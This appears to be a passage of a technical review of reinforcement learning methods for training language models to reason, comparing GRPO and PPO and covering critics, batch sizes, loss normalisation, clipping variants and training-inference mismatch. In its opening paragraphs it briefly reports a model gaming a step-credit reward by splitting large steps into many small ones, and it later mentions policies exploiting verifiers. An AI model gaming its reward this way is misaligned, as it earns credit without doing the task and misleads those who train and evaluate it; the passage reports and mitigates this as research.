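Crediting the correct steps before the first mistake beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points and added about a tenth to the time per training step. It requires less of the reward model than the other methods do, because the model only has to find the first mistake. Researchers can test the model on this because there is a definite right answer, but there is none for whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

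Even so, when Liu and colleagues credited the whole opening, the model learned to exploit the score by splitting large steps into many small ones, which moved more text in front of the first mistake. They stopped most of this by giving no credit to the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the prompt. For the instruction-tuned model, they also kept a sound opening's advantage from falling below zero.

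One of their arguments for saving good openings is weaker than it looks. It starts from a test in which a model failed 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in all 32 attempts, yet solved each of them when it continued from a sound opening taken from one of its failures. But the model got 32 new attempts from each opening, so a problem could receive about 1,000 extra attempts. The model might also have solved some of the eight with 1,000 more attempts from scratch.

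The quality of the judge limits all such methods. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between reliable but sparse outcome rewards and dense step scores that can be biased and exploited. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that purpose-built process reward models do worse than suitably prompted general language models on problems unlike those in the reward models' training data.

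Recent methods for agents that act over many turns tend to keep the outcome reward and add step scores as a correction. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) does this for models that operate software by clicking and typing. It normalises the outcome scores and step scores separately, then adds a fraction of each step score to the outcome score. If the fraction is 0.5 and a successful attempt has a normalised outcome score of +1, a useful click with a normalised step score of +0.8 gets a total of +1.4, and a redundant click with −1.2 gets +0.4. Training still makes the redundant click more likely, but by less than the useful one.

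Agents also allow a version of the tree that needs no judge. GiGPO, a method discussed in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, groups the points where different attempts reach the same state, such as a web page, and compares the results of the actions taken there. Two attempts can reach the same page by different routes, but two chains of thought almost never return to the same text once they diverge.

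### Why critics miss the turning points

PPO's critic is supposed to assign credit to individual tokens without step labels. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics do this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They took 64 responses from a model in training, cut each one off at 19 different points, and had the model finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct endings is a good estimate of the true chance of success at that point.

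The true chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's prediction hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. When the critic's predictions vary this little, PPO gives nearly the same advantage to every token in a response, much as GRPO does. Nobody measures the chance of success at every step during training because it takes too many completions. The test needed between about 156,000 and 311,000 extra completions for 64 responses.

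Part of the cause lies in the critic's training. With one reward *R* at the end, the critic's target is *R* at every token. If *v*ₜ is its prediction at token *t* and *v̄* is the average prediction over the response, its squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part is a penalty on any variation within the response. Suppose the true chance of success is 20% in the first half of a response and 80% in the second, and the answer turns out to be right. A critic that predicts these values has an error of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, where 0.09 is the penalty for variation. One that predicts 50% throughout has an error of 0.25. Over unlimited data the accurate critic would still have the lower average error, so the critic's flat predictions come from learning on limited samples. The other cause the researchers identify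 is that neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update thousands of times.

To address this, they train the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and add a fourth near the end of long responses. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the sparse critic |
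|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.6% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The spacing of the points matters as well as their number. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. The gain on the larger model was much smaller, and results varied noticeably between runs when the researchers changed the number of points, so the 6-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model may not be typical. But the experiment shows that the result of comparing GRPO with PPO depends partly on how well the critic is trained.

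### GRPO against PPO at different batch sizes

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran the broadest comparison of GRPO and PPO so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave both methods the same objective, so that the two differed only in how they computed advantages. They varied the task, how far PPO relied on its critic, and the batch size, which most earlier comparisons had kept fixed.

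PPO can judge a token by comparing the critic's prediction with the final reward. This is noisy because everything later in the response affects the reward. PPO can also compare the prediction with the critic's own prediction a little later, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping removes much of the noise but brings in the critic's errors. PPO normally mixes the two comparisons. When the researchers tried heavy, moderate and light reliance on the critic, the final reward had a weight of almost zero, 14% and 51%, respectively, at the first token of a long response.

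For mathematics, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a right-or-wrong reward and three runs per setting. For longer tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent, which issues commands to a computer over up to 64 turns and gets its reward from hidden tests at the end. Batch size is the number of responses, or attempts, per update. The scores are averages over five benchmarks for mathematics and two for terminal tasks.

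| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
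| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat the PPO setting that relied heavily on the critic and tied with the other two PPO settings. With the terminal agents, GRPO caught up only at a batch size of about 2,000, and at 512 it was still up to 5.9 points behind. Those agents had only one training run per setting, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

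A batch of 4 also puts GRPO at a particular disadvantage. The batch contained two responses to each of two problems. Even at a 50% success rate, the scores would match within both pairs a quarter of the time, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. R1-Zero, by comparison, used 512 responses per update.

In both tasks, the critics also received information hidden from the policy, namely the reference solution in mathematics and the grading tests for the terminal agents. Removing the reference solution changed the average mathematics score by no more than 0.3 points, but the researchers report no such check for the terminal agents.

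### Bias, noise and the crossover

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two properties of an update. One is its alignment, *c*, which measures how closely the average update points along the true policy gradient. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls when bootstrapping brings in the critic's errors. The other is the noise scale, ν, which measures how much updates from single responses scatter around their average, relative to the size of that average. For a batch of *B* responses, the expected match between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

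$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the match above *c*. A method with low noise and imperfect alignment therefore wins at small batches, and a noisy method with better alignment wins at large ones. They are equal at

$$B^{*}=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-r\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{r-1},\qquad r=\left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2$$

In words, the crossover comes later when GRPO is much noisier than PPO, and also when the critic costs PPO little alignment.

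Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000, while PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 400. Then *r* is 1 / 0.64, or 1.5625, and the crossover is (1,000 − 1.5625 × 400) / 0.5625, or about 667 responses. With a batch of 64 responses, PPO's match is higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.25 for GRPO. With 4,096 responses, GRPO's is higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.76 for PPO.

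If PPO relies less on its critic, its alignment might rise to 0.95 and its noise scale to 700. The crossover then moves to a batch size of about 2,080, and at 4,096 the two methods are nearly level, with PPO at 0.88 and GRPO at 0.90. This is why, in mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO when PPO relied heavily on its critic but only drew level when PPO relied on it less. Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover batch size, so anything that makes a task noisier keeps the critic ahead up to larger batches.

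Longer tasks are noisier because one reward covers more actions. Wei and colleagues measured this in two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, the crossover batch size at which GRPO matches PPO with heavy reliance on the critic rose from 4 to 65,536 over the same range. The formula closely predicted the measured crossovers.

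These measurements come from tiny networks with a simple optimiser. Language-model training uses responses from slightly older policies and an optimiser that rescales the gradient, and both make the formula a less reliable guide to the result. The formula is therefore better for understanding the trend than for computing a batch size in advance. Bootstrapping mattered little in the control tasks, since PPO did equally well when it used the critic only as a baseline. The critic helped there by reducing noise.

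### Choosing a group size, a batch size and a critic

In GRPO, batch size is the number of prompts multiplied by the group size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 128 prompts with 8 responses each, and on 64 prompts with 16 each. Progress per response was about the same in both runs, and also when they doubled the number of prompts in each. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* reports that at a batch size of 4,096, groups of 16 came within 0.015 of the best possible match with the true gradient.

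A group size of 8 or 16 is therefore a reasonable default, and the total number of responses matters more than how they are divided into groups. But Li, Wang and colleagues favoured problems that the model solved about half the time and counted only responses from groups with mixed scores. On problems that the model rarely solves, small groups waste many more responses than this comparison shows. PPO doesn't need groups, so it can use a different prompt for every response in the batch.

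The learning rate should change with the batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and measured how long the model took to reach about 77% on AIME problems with the same hardware.

| Responses per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
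| 8,192 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 (not adjusted) | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Larger batches saved time up to 8,192 responses, because chips generate text more efficiently when they work on many responses at once. Beyond that size, the model needed 60% more responses to reach the target, which outweighed the gain in speed. The best size will differ with other models and hardware, but leaving the learning rate unchanged clearly has a drawback.

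PPO's lead at small batches might have been smaller with a tuned learning rate. Wei and colleagues used a rate of one millionth for language models at every batch size from 4 to 4,096. A rate that suits batches in the hundreds is probably too high for a batch of 4, and that would hurt GRPO more than PPO because GRPO is noisier.

For short mathematics problems with several hundred responses or more per update, GRPO is the sensible first choice. PPO led by at most 0.8 points at a batch of 256 and had no clear lead at 1,024. It also needs more tuning and memory for another large network. For agents that work through dozens of turns, a critic is worth trying when the budget allows only a few hundred attempts per update. Relying on it lightly or moderately is safer than relying on it heavily, because a larger batch can't remove the critic's errors.

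Comparisons of compute support the same conclusion. With the terminal agents, moderate PPO at a batch of 128 did about as well as GRPO at 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for training the critic beforehand, which several runs can share, but even with those hours included PPO needed less than half as much as GRPO. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18% to 29% less compute. Generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in these runs, not counting the computers that ran the agents' commands. Using extra computation to learn from each attempt is more worthwhile when attempts take more computation to produce.

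## Setting the loss: length, normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty

The name GRPO now covers a family of losses, so two runs with the same model, problems and batch size can still turn out very differently. Shao and colleagues' original loss divides by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, clips each token's probability ratio, and adds a KL penalty. Later researchers have changed or removed each of these.

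### Dividing by response length

In the original loss, every response in a group has the same total weight, regardless of length. In a group of eight with two correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 100 tokens, that is −0.0058 per token, and over 1,000 tokens it is −0.00058, so the longer wrong response is penalised a tenth as much per token. Among correct responses, the loss favours brevity because it reinforces each token of a short response more strongly.

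This can do more than weaken a penalty. Suppose the two correct responses have 400 tokens each, three wrong ones have 100 each, and the other three wrong ones have 1,000 each. The table shows the push on each token in thousandths. The values in the last column are calculated without the standard deviation, and with every response divided by a constant 1,000.

| Response | Original GRPO | Constant divisor |
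|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens (2) | +4.33 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens (3) | −5.77 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens (3) | −0.58 | −0.25 |

A very simple policy might have only these eight responses as options, all equally likely at first. Their probabilities must add up to one, so a response becomes more likely only if its push is above the average of all eight. Under the original loss that average is −1.30. The long wrong responses are above it, at −0.58, so the update makes them more likely. With the constant divisor the average is zero, and long and short wrong responses lose probability equally.

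*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* pointed out this bias in March 2025 and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right":

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right],\qquad A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R)$$

*L* is a constant, such as the maximum response length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with the GRPO and Dr. GRPO losses. Response length rose with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO, but not Dr. GRPO, it kept rising after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. The researchers plotted these results as curves and gave no figure for how much of the growth the correction removed.

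The bias also appears in PPO code. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but the researchers found that five popular open-source implementations do. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Longer responses in PPO runs built on these implementations are therefore not independent evidence that reasoning is developing.

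This weakens the case for using response length as a measure of reasoning, since the loss can cause part of the growth. But it doesn't refute the selection argument, because length still rose with the reward under the corrected loss. The bias also pushes correct responses to become shorter, so it can't directly explain why they grow. How much the bias affected R1-Zero is unclear, because *DeepSeek-R1* writes the loss for whole responses and does not show how it averages over tokens. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately helps distinguish the two causes. If only the wrong ones keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, the division by length is a likely reason.

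*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it another way, by adding up the loss over all tokens in a group and dividing by the total number of tokens. In the group above, each of the 4,100 tokens would have a weight of 1/4,100. The researchers had noticed that the original loss barely penalised the gibberish and repetition often found in very long responses, and that it also made good long solutions harder to learn from.

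Weighting every token equally does not help every model. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested common changes to the loss one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Token-level averaging improved the 8-billion-parameter base model, especially on hard problems. The version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason usually learned faster and reached higher final scores with the original averaging over responses. The researchers suggest that such a model already reasons stably and needs the change less.

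### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, because this division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects mainly to computing the standard deviation separately for each problem. Normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of the problems.

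If the model gets one of eight responses right on one problem and four of eight on another, dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives a correct response an advantage of +2.65 on the first problem and +1.00 on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of all 16 rewards in the batch, which is 0.46, gives +1.89 and +1.08. This reduces the ratio between the two advantages from 2.65 to 1.75.

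Later tests support keeping the division by a standard deviation, but using the batch's instead of the group's. Liu and colleagues compared the two, subtracting the group's mean in both cases, and the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better results on both sizes of base model. They then combined this normalisation with token-level averaging and PPO's ordinary clipping. On base models, the combination beat both GRPO and the full DAPO method on average over six mathematics benchmarks.

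Even dividing by the batch's standard deviation can cause trouble when the problems are too easy. In another test, the models trained on 5,000 problems from GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH. They soon gave nearly the same results every time, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it inflated the advantages. Without the division, training was steadier and the models were more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues, who found that normalisation by itself had little effect.

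Scaling every problem's gradient by the same constant has little effect, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely cancels it. The division is harmful when it changes the relative weight of problems or makes the size of the gradient jump from one batch to the next.

### When the responses become too alike

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At each position it is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

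where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. In entropy collapse, the average falls quickly early in training and the responses in a group become nearly identical. They then tend to get the same score, so the group teaches the policy nothing.

*DAPO* reports that plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model on which DeepSeek had reached 47%. It traces part of the problem to the upper clipping limit, which is proportional to a token's old probability. With ε at 0.2, a token that started at 1% gets no further gradient above 1.2%, while a token that started at 90% has a limit of 108% and so can never hit it. The limit therefore restricts increases mainly for unlikely tokens. In the run, the tokens that hit it had an average probability below 20%.

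The team's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2%. The limit resets with each batch of samples, so the difference compounds. If the token rose exactly to its limit each time, it would need 16 batches to get from 1% to 50%, down from 22 at the old setting. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training drive token probabilities to zero.

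DAPO combines clip-higher and token-level averaging with two other changes. The first, dynamic sampling, fills each batch with mixed-score groups. The second deals with overlong responses. The team first tried ignoring the loss from responses that hit the 20,480-token limit, which it calls overlong filtering. It then added a penalty that grew from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens lost half a point.

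The team added the changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 each time.

| Loss | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | 3 |
| + token-level averaging | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

The two largest gains thus came from how the run treated unfinished and uninformative responses. Clip-higher and token-level averaging, the changes that got the most attention in later work on the loss, together added 3 points. These gains depend on the order in which the changes were added, and a change added first might have contributed more or less if added last. AIME also has only 30 problems, although the team averaged scores over 32 attempts at each.

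DAPO passed DeepSeek's score in half as many updates. Halving the updates did not halve the compute, because dynamic sampling discards many responses, though the team reports that this did not lengthen training much.

Clip-higher doesn't help every model either. Liu and colleagues found that it had little effect on the entropy of their base models, where clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens, and that it sometimes lowered accuracy. In the instruction-trained models, it slowed the loss of entropy and improved results. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with a limit of 0.32, the highest they tried, and the 8-billion-parameter model with 0.28. At 0.2, the tokens that hit the limit most often were connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can change the direction of the reasoning. At 0.28, they were mostly common words such as "is" and "the".

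Clip-higher has no effect in a run that takes one gradient step per batch, because such a run never clips. DAPO took 16 steps per batch, so clipping could occur. If entropy collapses in a one-step run, clipping is not the cause, and the first things to check are the difficulty of the problems, the sampling temperature and the learning rate.

### Limiting the weight without losing the gradient

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had the same problem with rare tokens and solved it differently. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its early GRPO runs failed to bring out long reasoning, and controlled tests pointed to clipping as the cause. Its base model gave words like "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" low probabilities. When such a word appeared in a correct response, the first update often raised its probability beyond the clipping limit, so the word contributed nothing to the other 15 updates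 on that batch. DAPO's higher limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

The company's method, CISPO, limits the weight of a token's gradient and never removes the gradient itself. Each token contributes

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\,\hat A\,\log\pi_\theta$$

where sg means that the program treats the bracket as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Take the token from the worked update, with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1.73. In GRPO, with a limit of 1.2, it has no gradient. With the same limit, CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, slightly less than the 2.25 it would have without any limit.

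MiniMax compared CISPO, GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's training problems. CISPO scored highest on AIME 2024 after the same number of updates, and matched DAPO with half as many. The drawback is that CISPO lacks PPO's stopping rule. It keeps raising a token's probability for as long as the batch is in use, even after the token has become much more likely, so the learning rate and the number of updates per batch have to keep the policy from moving too far.

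DeepSeek seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a very loose clipping value of 10 because, it reports, a lower value cuts off the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable. If the resulting limits of 1 + 10 = 11 and 1 − 10 = −9 apply to each token's probability ratio, they hardly limit anything, and the lower one has no effect because a ratio can't be negative.

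### One ratio for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues against using token ratios at all. The ratios are meant to serve as importance-sampling weights. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. It relies on many samples so that errors in the weights average out, but a response supplies only one sample of the next token after each exact stretch of text. The researchers therefore think that token ratios correct nothing and only add noise, which builds up over long responses and can end in a collapse that can't be fixed by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

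Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the whole response, so *s*ᵢ is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8, then *s*ᵢ is the cube root of 1.08, or 1.026. GSPO gives all three tokens this weight and either keeps or clips the whole response. Over thousands of tokens the mean stays very close to 1, so the clipping limits have to be much tighter. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

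The need was greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the model chose for the same response. The token ratios then fluctuated widely, and GRPO failed to train properly. The team had previously used Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen during sampling and uses them again when computing the ratios. This works but requires extra memory and communication between chips. GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher scores than GRPO with Routing Replay for the same compute.

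GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO in these runs and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The faster learning may instead come from the clipping, with weighting by the ratio hardly mattering. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same Qwen3 model with GSPO's clipping, once with the response ratio as a weight and once without, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The clipping limits make this result unsurprising, because removing the weight changes almost nothing if nearly every unclipped response has a ratio within a few hundredths of a percent of 1.

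The correct importance weight for a response is its full probability ratio. GSPO takes the nth root of that ratio, where n is the number of tokens, to keep the numbers manageable. The same clipping limit therefore lets the probability of a longer response change more. With a limit of 0.0004 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely before clipping, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely.

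That calculation may also explain R1's clipping value. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the ratio for the whole response, without taking a root, although its remark about lost gradients refers to tokens. If the formula is meant literally, a limit of 11 on a 6,000-token response works out at 0.04% per token, the same as GSPO's upper limit, so the setting would be strict for long responses.

Two of the earlier objections also apply to GSPO, because it still divides each response's gradient by its length and each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's shared ratio blurs differences between tokens, and that its tight clipping limits can slow learning. GMPO, a related method, also uses a geometric mean but keeps the token-level ratios, according to *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

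### Whether to keep the KL penalty

Many teams have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so there is no reason to keep it close. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty is there to stop the model from writing text unfamiliar to a learned reward model, which is unnecessary when the reward comes from a rule that compares answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

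The argument is weaker when the policy can exploit the verifier, because the penalty may then still slow it down.

Direct evidence on the KL penalty is limited and mixed. DAPO's table of gains doesn't include the effect of removing it. In Sullivan and Koller's comparison, ordinary GRPO did better with the penalty than without it on both small models. This suggests the penalty can be useful, but doesn't settle whether it helps large models.

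There is also a mathematical criticism of how GRPO applies it. The estimate *D* = *x* − log *x* − 1 has the right average value, but training uses its gradient, and that has a different average. On the first step after sampling,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta D\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

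This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The gradient of the intended divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), has −log *x* in place of 1 − *x*. The two terms are nearly equal only when the policy is close to the reference model. In this table, a positive number lowers the token's probability.

| Token under the policy, compared with the reference | *x* | GRPO's pull, 1 − *x* | Intended pull, −log *x* |
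|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 100 times as likely | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 100 times less likely | 100 | −99 | −4.6 |

GRPO's swapped divergence is large when the policy stops writing text that the reference model would write, whereas the intended one is large when the policy writes text that the reference model would not. GRPO's penalty is therefore weakest at discouraging strange new text, the kind that a reward model can wrongly score highly.

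It can also produce sudden large gradients. At β = 0.04, a token with *x* = 100 gets a push of 4.0, and one with *x* = 1,000 gets 40. For comparison, the only correct response in a group of eight gets +2.65. The current policy rarely samples tokens with such a high *x*, but they can appear in responses sampled several updates earlier. At R1's β of 0.001, the two pushes are only 0.1 and 1.

A team that wants the penalty to pull the model toward the reference model as intended can add β log *x* to each token's advantage as a constant. PPO does something similar when it subtracts the penalty from the reward. R1 uses another compromise, a small β and a regularly updated reference model, which keeps *x* near 1, where the two versions agree.

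### When the sampling and training programs disagree

All these ratios rely on the sampling and training programs giving each token the same probability, but rounding differences prevent this. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The probabilities also differ because teams often run the sampling program at lower precision for speed, or let it fall several updates behind.

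At MiniMax, the disagreement stopped the reward from rising. The correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only a little above 0.9. The company traced most of the error to the model's last layer and raised that layer's precision to 32 bits. This brought the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a setup in which the two programs match exactly to show that even small differences in token probabilities can cause training to collapse on their own.

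Why rounding errors should do this is not obvious, since fine-tuning on text from a completely different model is usually stable. Marek and Ryabinin trace the difference to a feedback loop. At any point in a response, with *q* as the sampling program's probabilities and *s* as the gradient of the training program's log-probability for a token, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

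The covariance depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift pulls the training program's probabilities toward the sampling program's regardless of which tokens those were, and it is zero when the probabilities match.

Suppose a policy chooses between tokens A and B and earns a reward of 1 either way, so it has nothing to learn. The training program gives A a probability of 50%, but rounding raises it to 51% in the sampling program. The expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is then 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01. After each update, the sampling program receives the new parameters and adds its error again, so A's probability keeps rising. With a step size of 1 and a constant error, it reaches 73% after 100 updates. If the sampling program never changed, A's probability would stop rising at 51%.

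Subtracting the group's average reward reduces the drift but does not remove it. Although the advantages add up to zero over the group, the expected advantage is positive after a promising start to a response and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at the points where there is something to learn.

An earlier remedy, from Yao, Liu and colleagues, is truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probability in the training program to its probability in the sampling program, capped at a value such as 2. The cap is necessary because rare tokens can have huge ratios, but it leaves some of the drift uncorrected. Several popular training libraries have adopted this method.

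Masking drops the doubtful samples instead of reweighting them. It can remove single tokens with extreme ratios or whole responses. One rule in *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library Swift, drops a response that is too far from the current policy, but only if its advantage is negative. This makes sense because a log-probability can fall without limit, so repeatedly pushing down old responses can do unlimited damage. In tests by Marek and Ryabinin, training on a fixed set of old responses was stable only when no reward was negative.

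Their own remedy, score centering, subtracts the drift directly by replacing each token's *s* with *s* − 𝔼[*s*], where 𝔼[*s*] is the average of *s* under the sampling program's probabilities. In the two-token example, the gradients for A and B change from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.49 and −0.51, and the expected push becomes 0.51 × 0.49 − 0.49 × 0.51 = 0. Storing the probabilities of all 152,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 long responses, so the researchers store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest. This worked as well as the exact version and added less than 1% to the running time.

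Score centering was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with the precision of the sampling program reduced in stages. With the smallest reduction, training was stable without correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With the next, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With the largest reduction, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

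Score centering alone worked less well when the samples were old. In a smaller model whose sampling program received new parameters only every 64 updates, combining score centering with truncation or masking worked best. Training with ordinary PPO clipping or DAPO's version did not collapse in this test but did under low precision, presumably because clipping was designed to handle changes in the policy, not numerical errors.

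These tests used deliberately extreme settings and short responses as a stand-in for long runs with mild errors. This substitution is reasonable if drift builds up over time, but few teams run at such low precision, and the correction made no visible difference at the mildest setting. A later variant, *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), adds a KL penalty that compares the policy with the one that sampled the responses, whereas Shao and colleagues' penalty compares it with a fixed reference model.

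*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats mismatch as an optimisation problem. In an online summary, Zhang, Li and colleagues report that gradient noise and mismatch grow together during training, and that importance sampling can fail in longer runs. They propose lowering the learning rate on a schedule. This fits the idea of accumulating drift fairly well, because smaller steps slow that build-up. It is also easy to try first.

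### Symptoms, remedies and what published models use

Most of these failures leave recognisable signs in the training logs:

| Setting | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Division by response length | Wrong responses keep getting longer after the reward levels off | Divide by a constant, or average over all tokens |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Very easy and very hard problems dominate the updates | Use the batch's standard deviation, or none if the problems are easy |
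| Upper clipping limit too low | Entropy falls fast, responses in a group look alike, and mostly rare tokens hit the limit | Raise the upper limit, cap the weight as in CISPO, or take fewer steps per batch |
| Token ratios in a mixture-of-experts model | Ratios swing widely after a single update, and training collapses | Routing Replay, or one ratio per response |
| KL penalty too strong | The reward stalls while the policy stays close to the reference model | Lower β, replace the reference model regularly, or drop the penalty |
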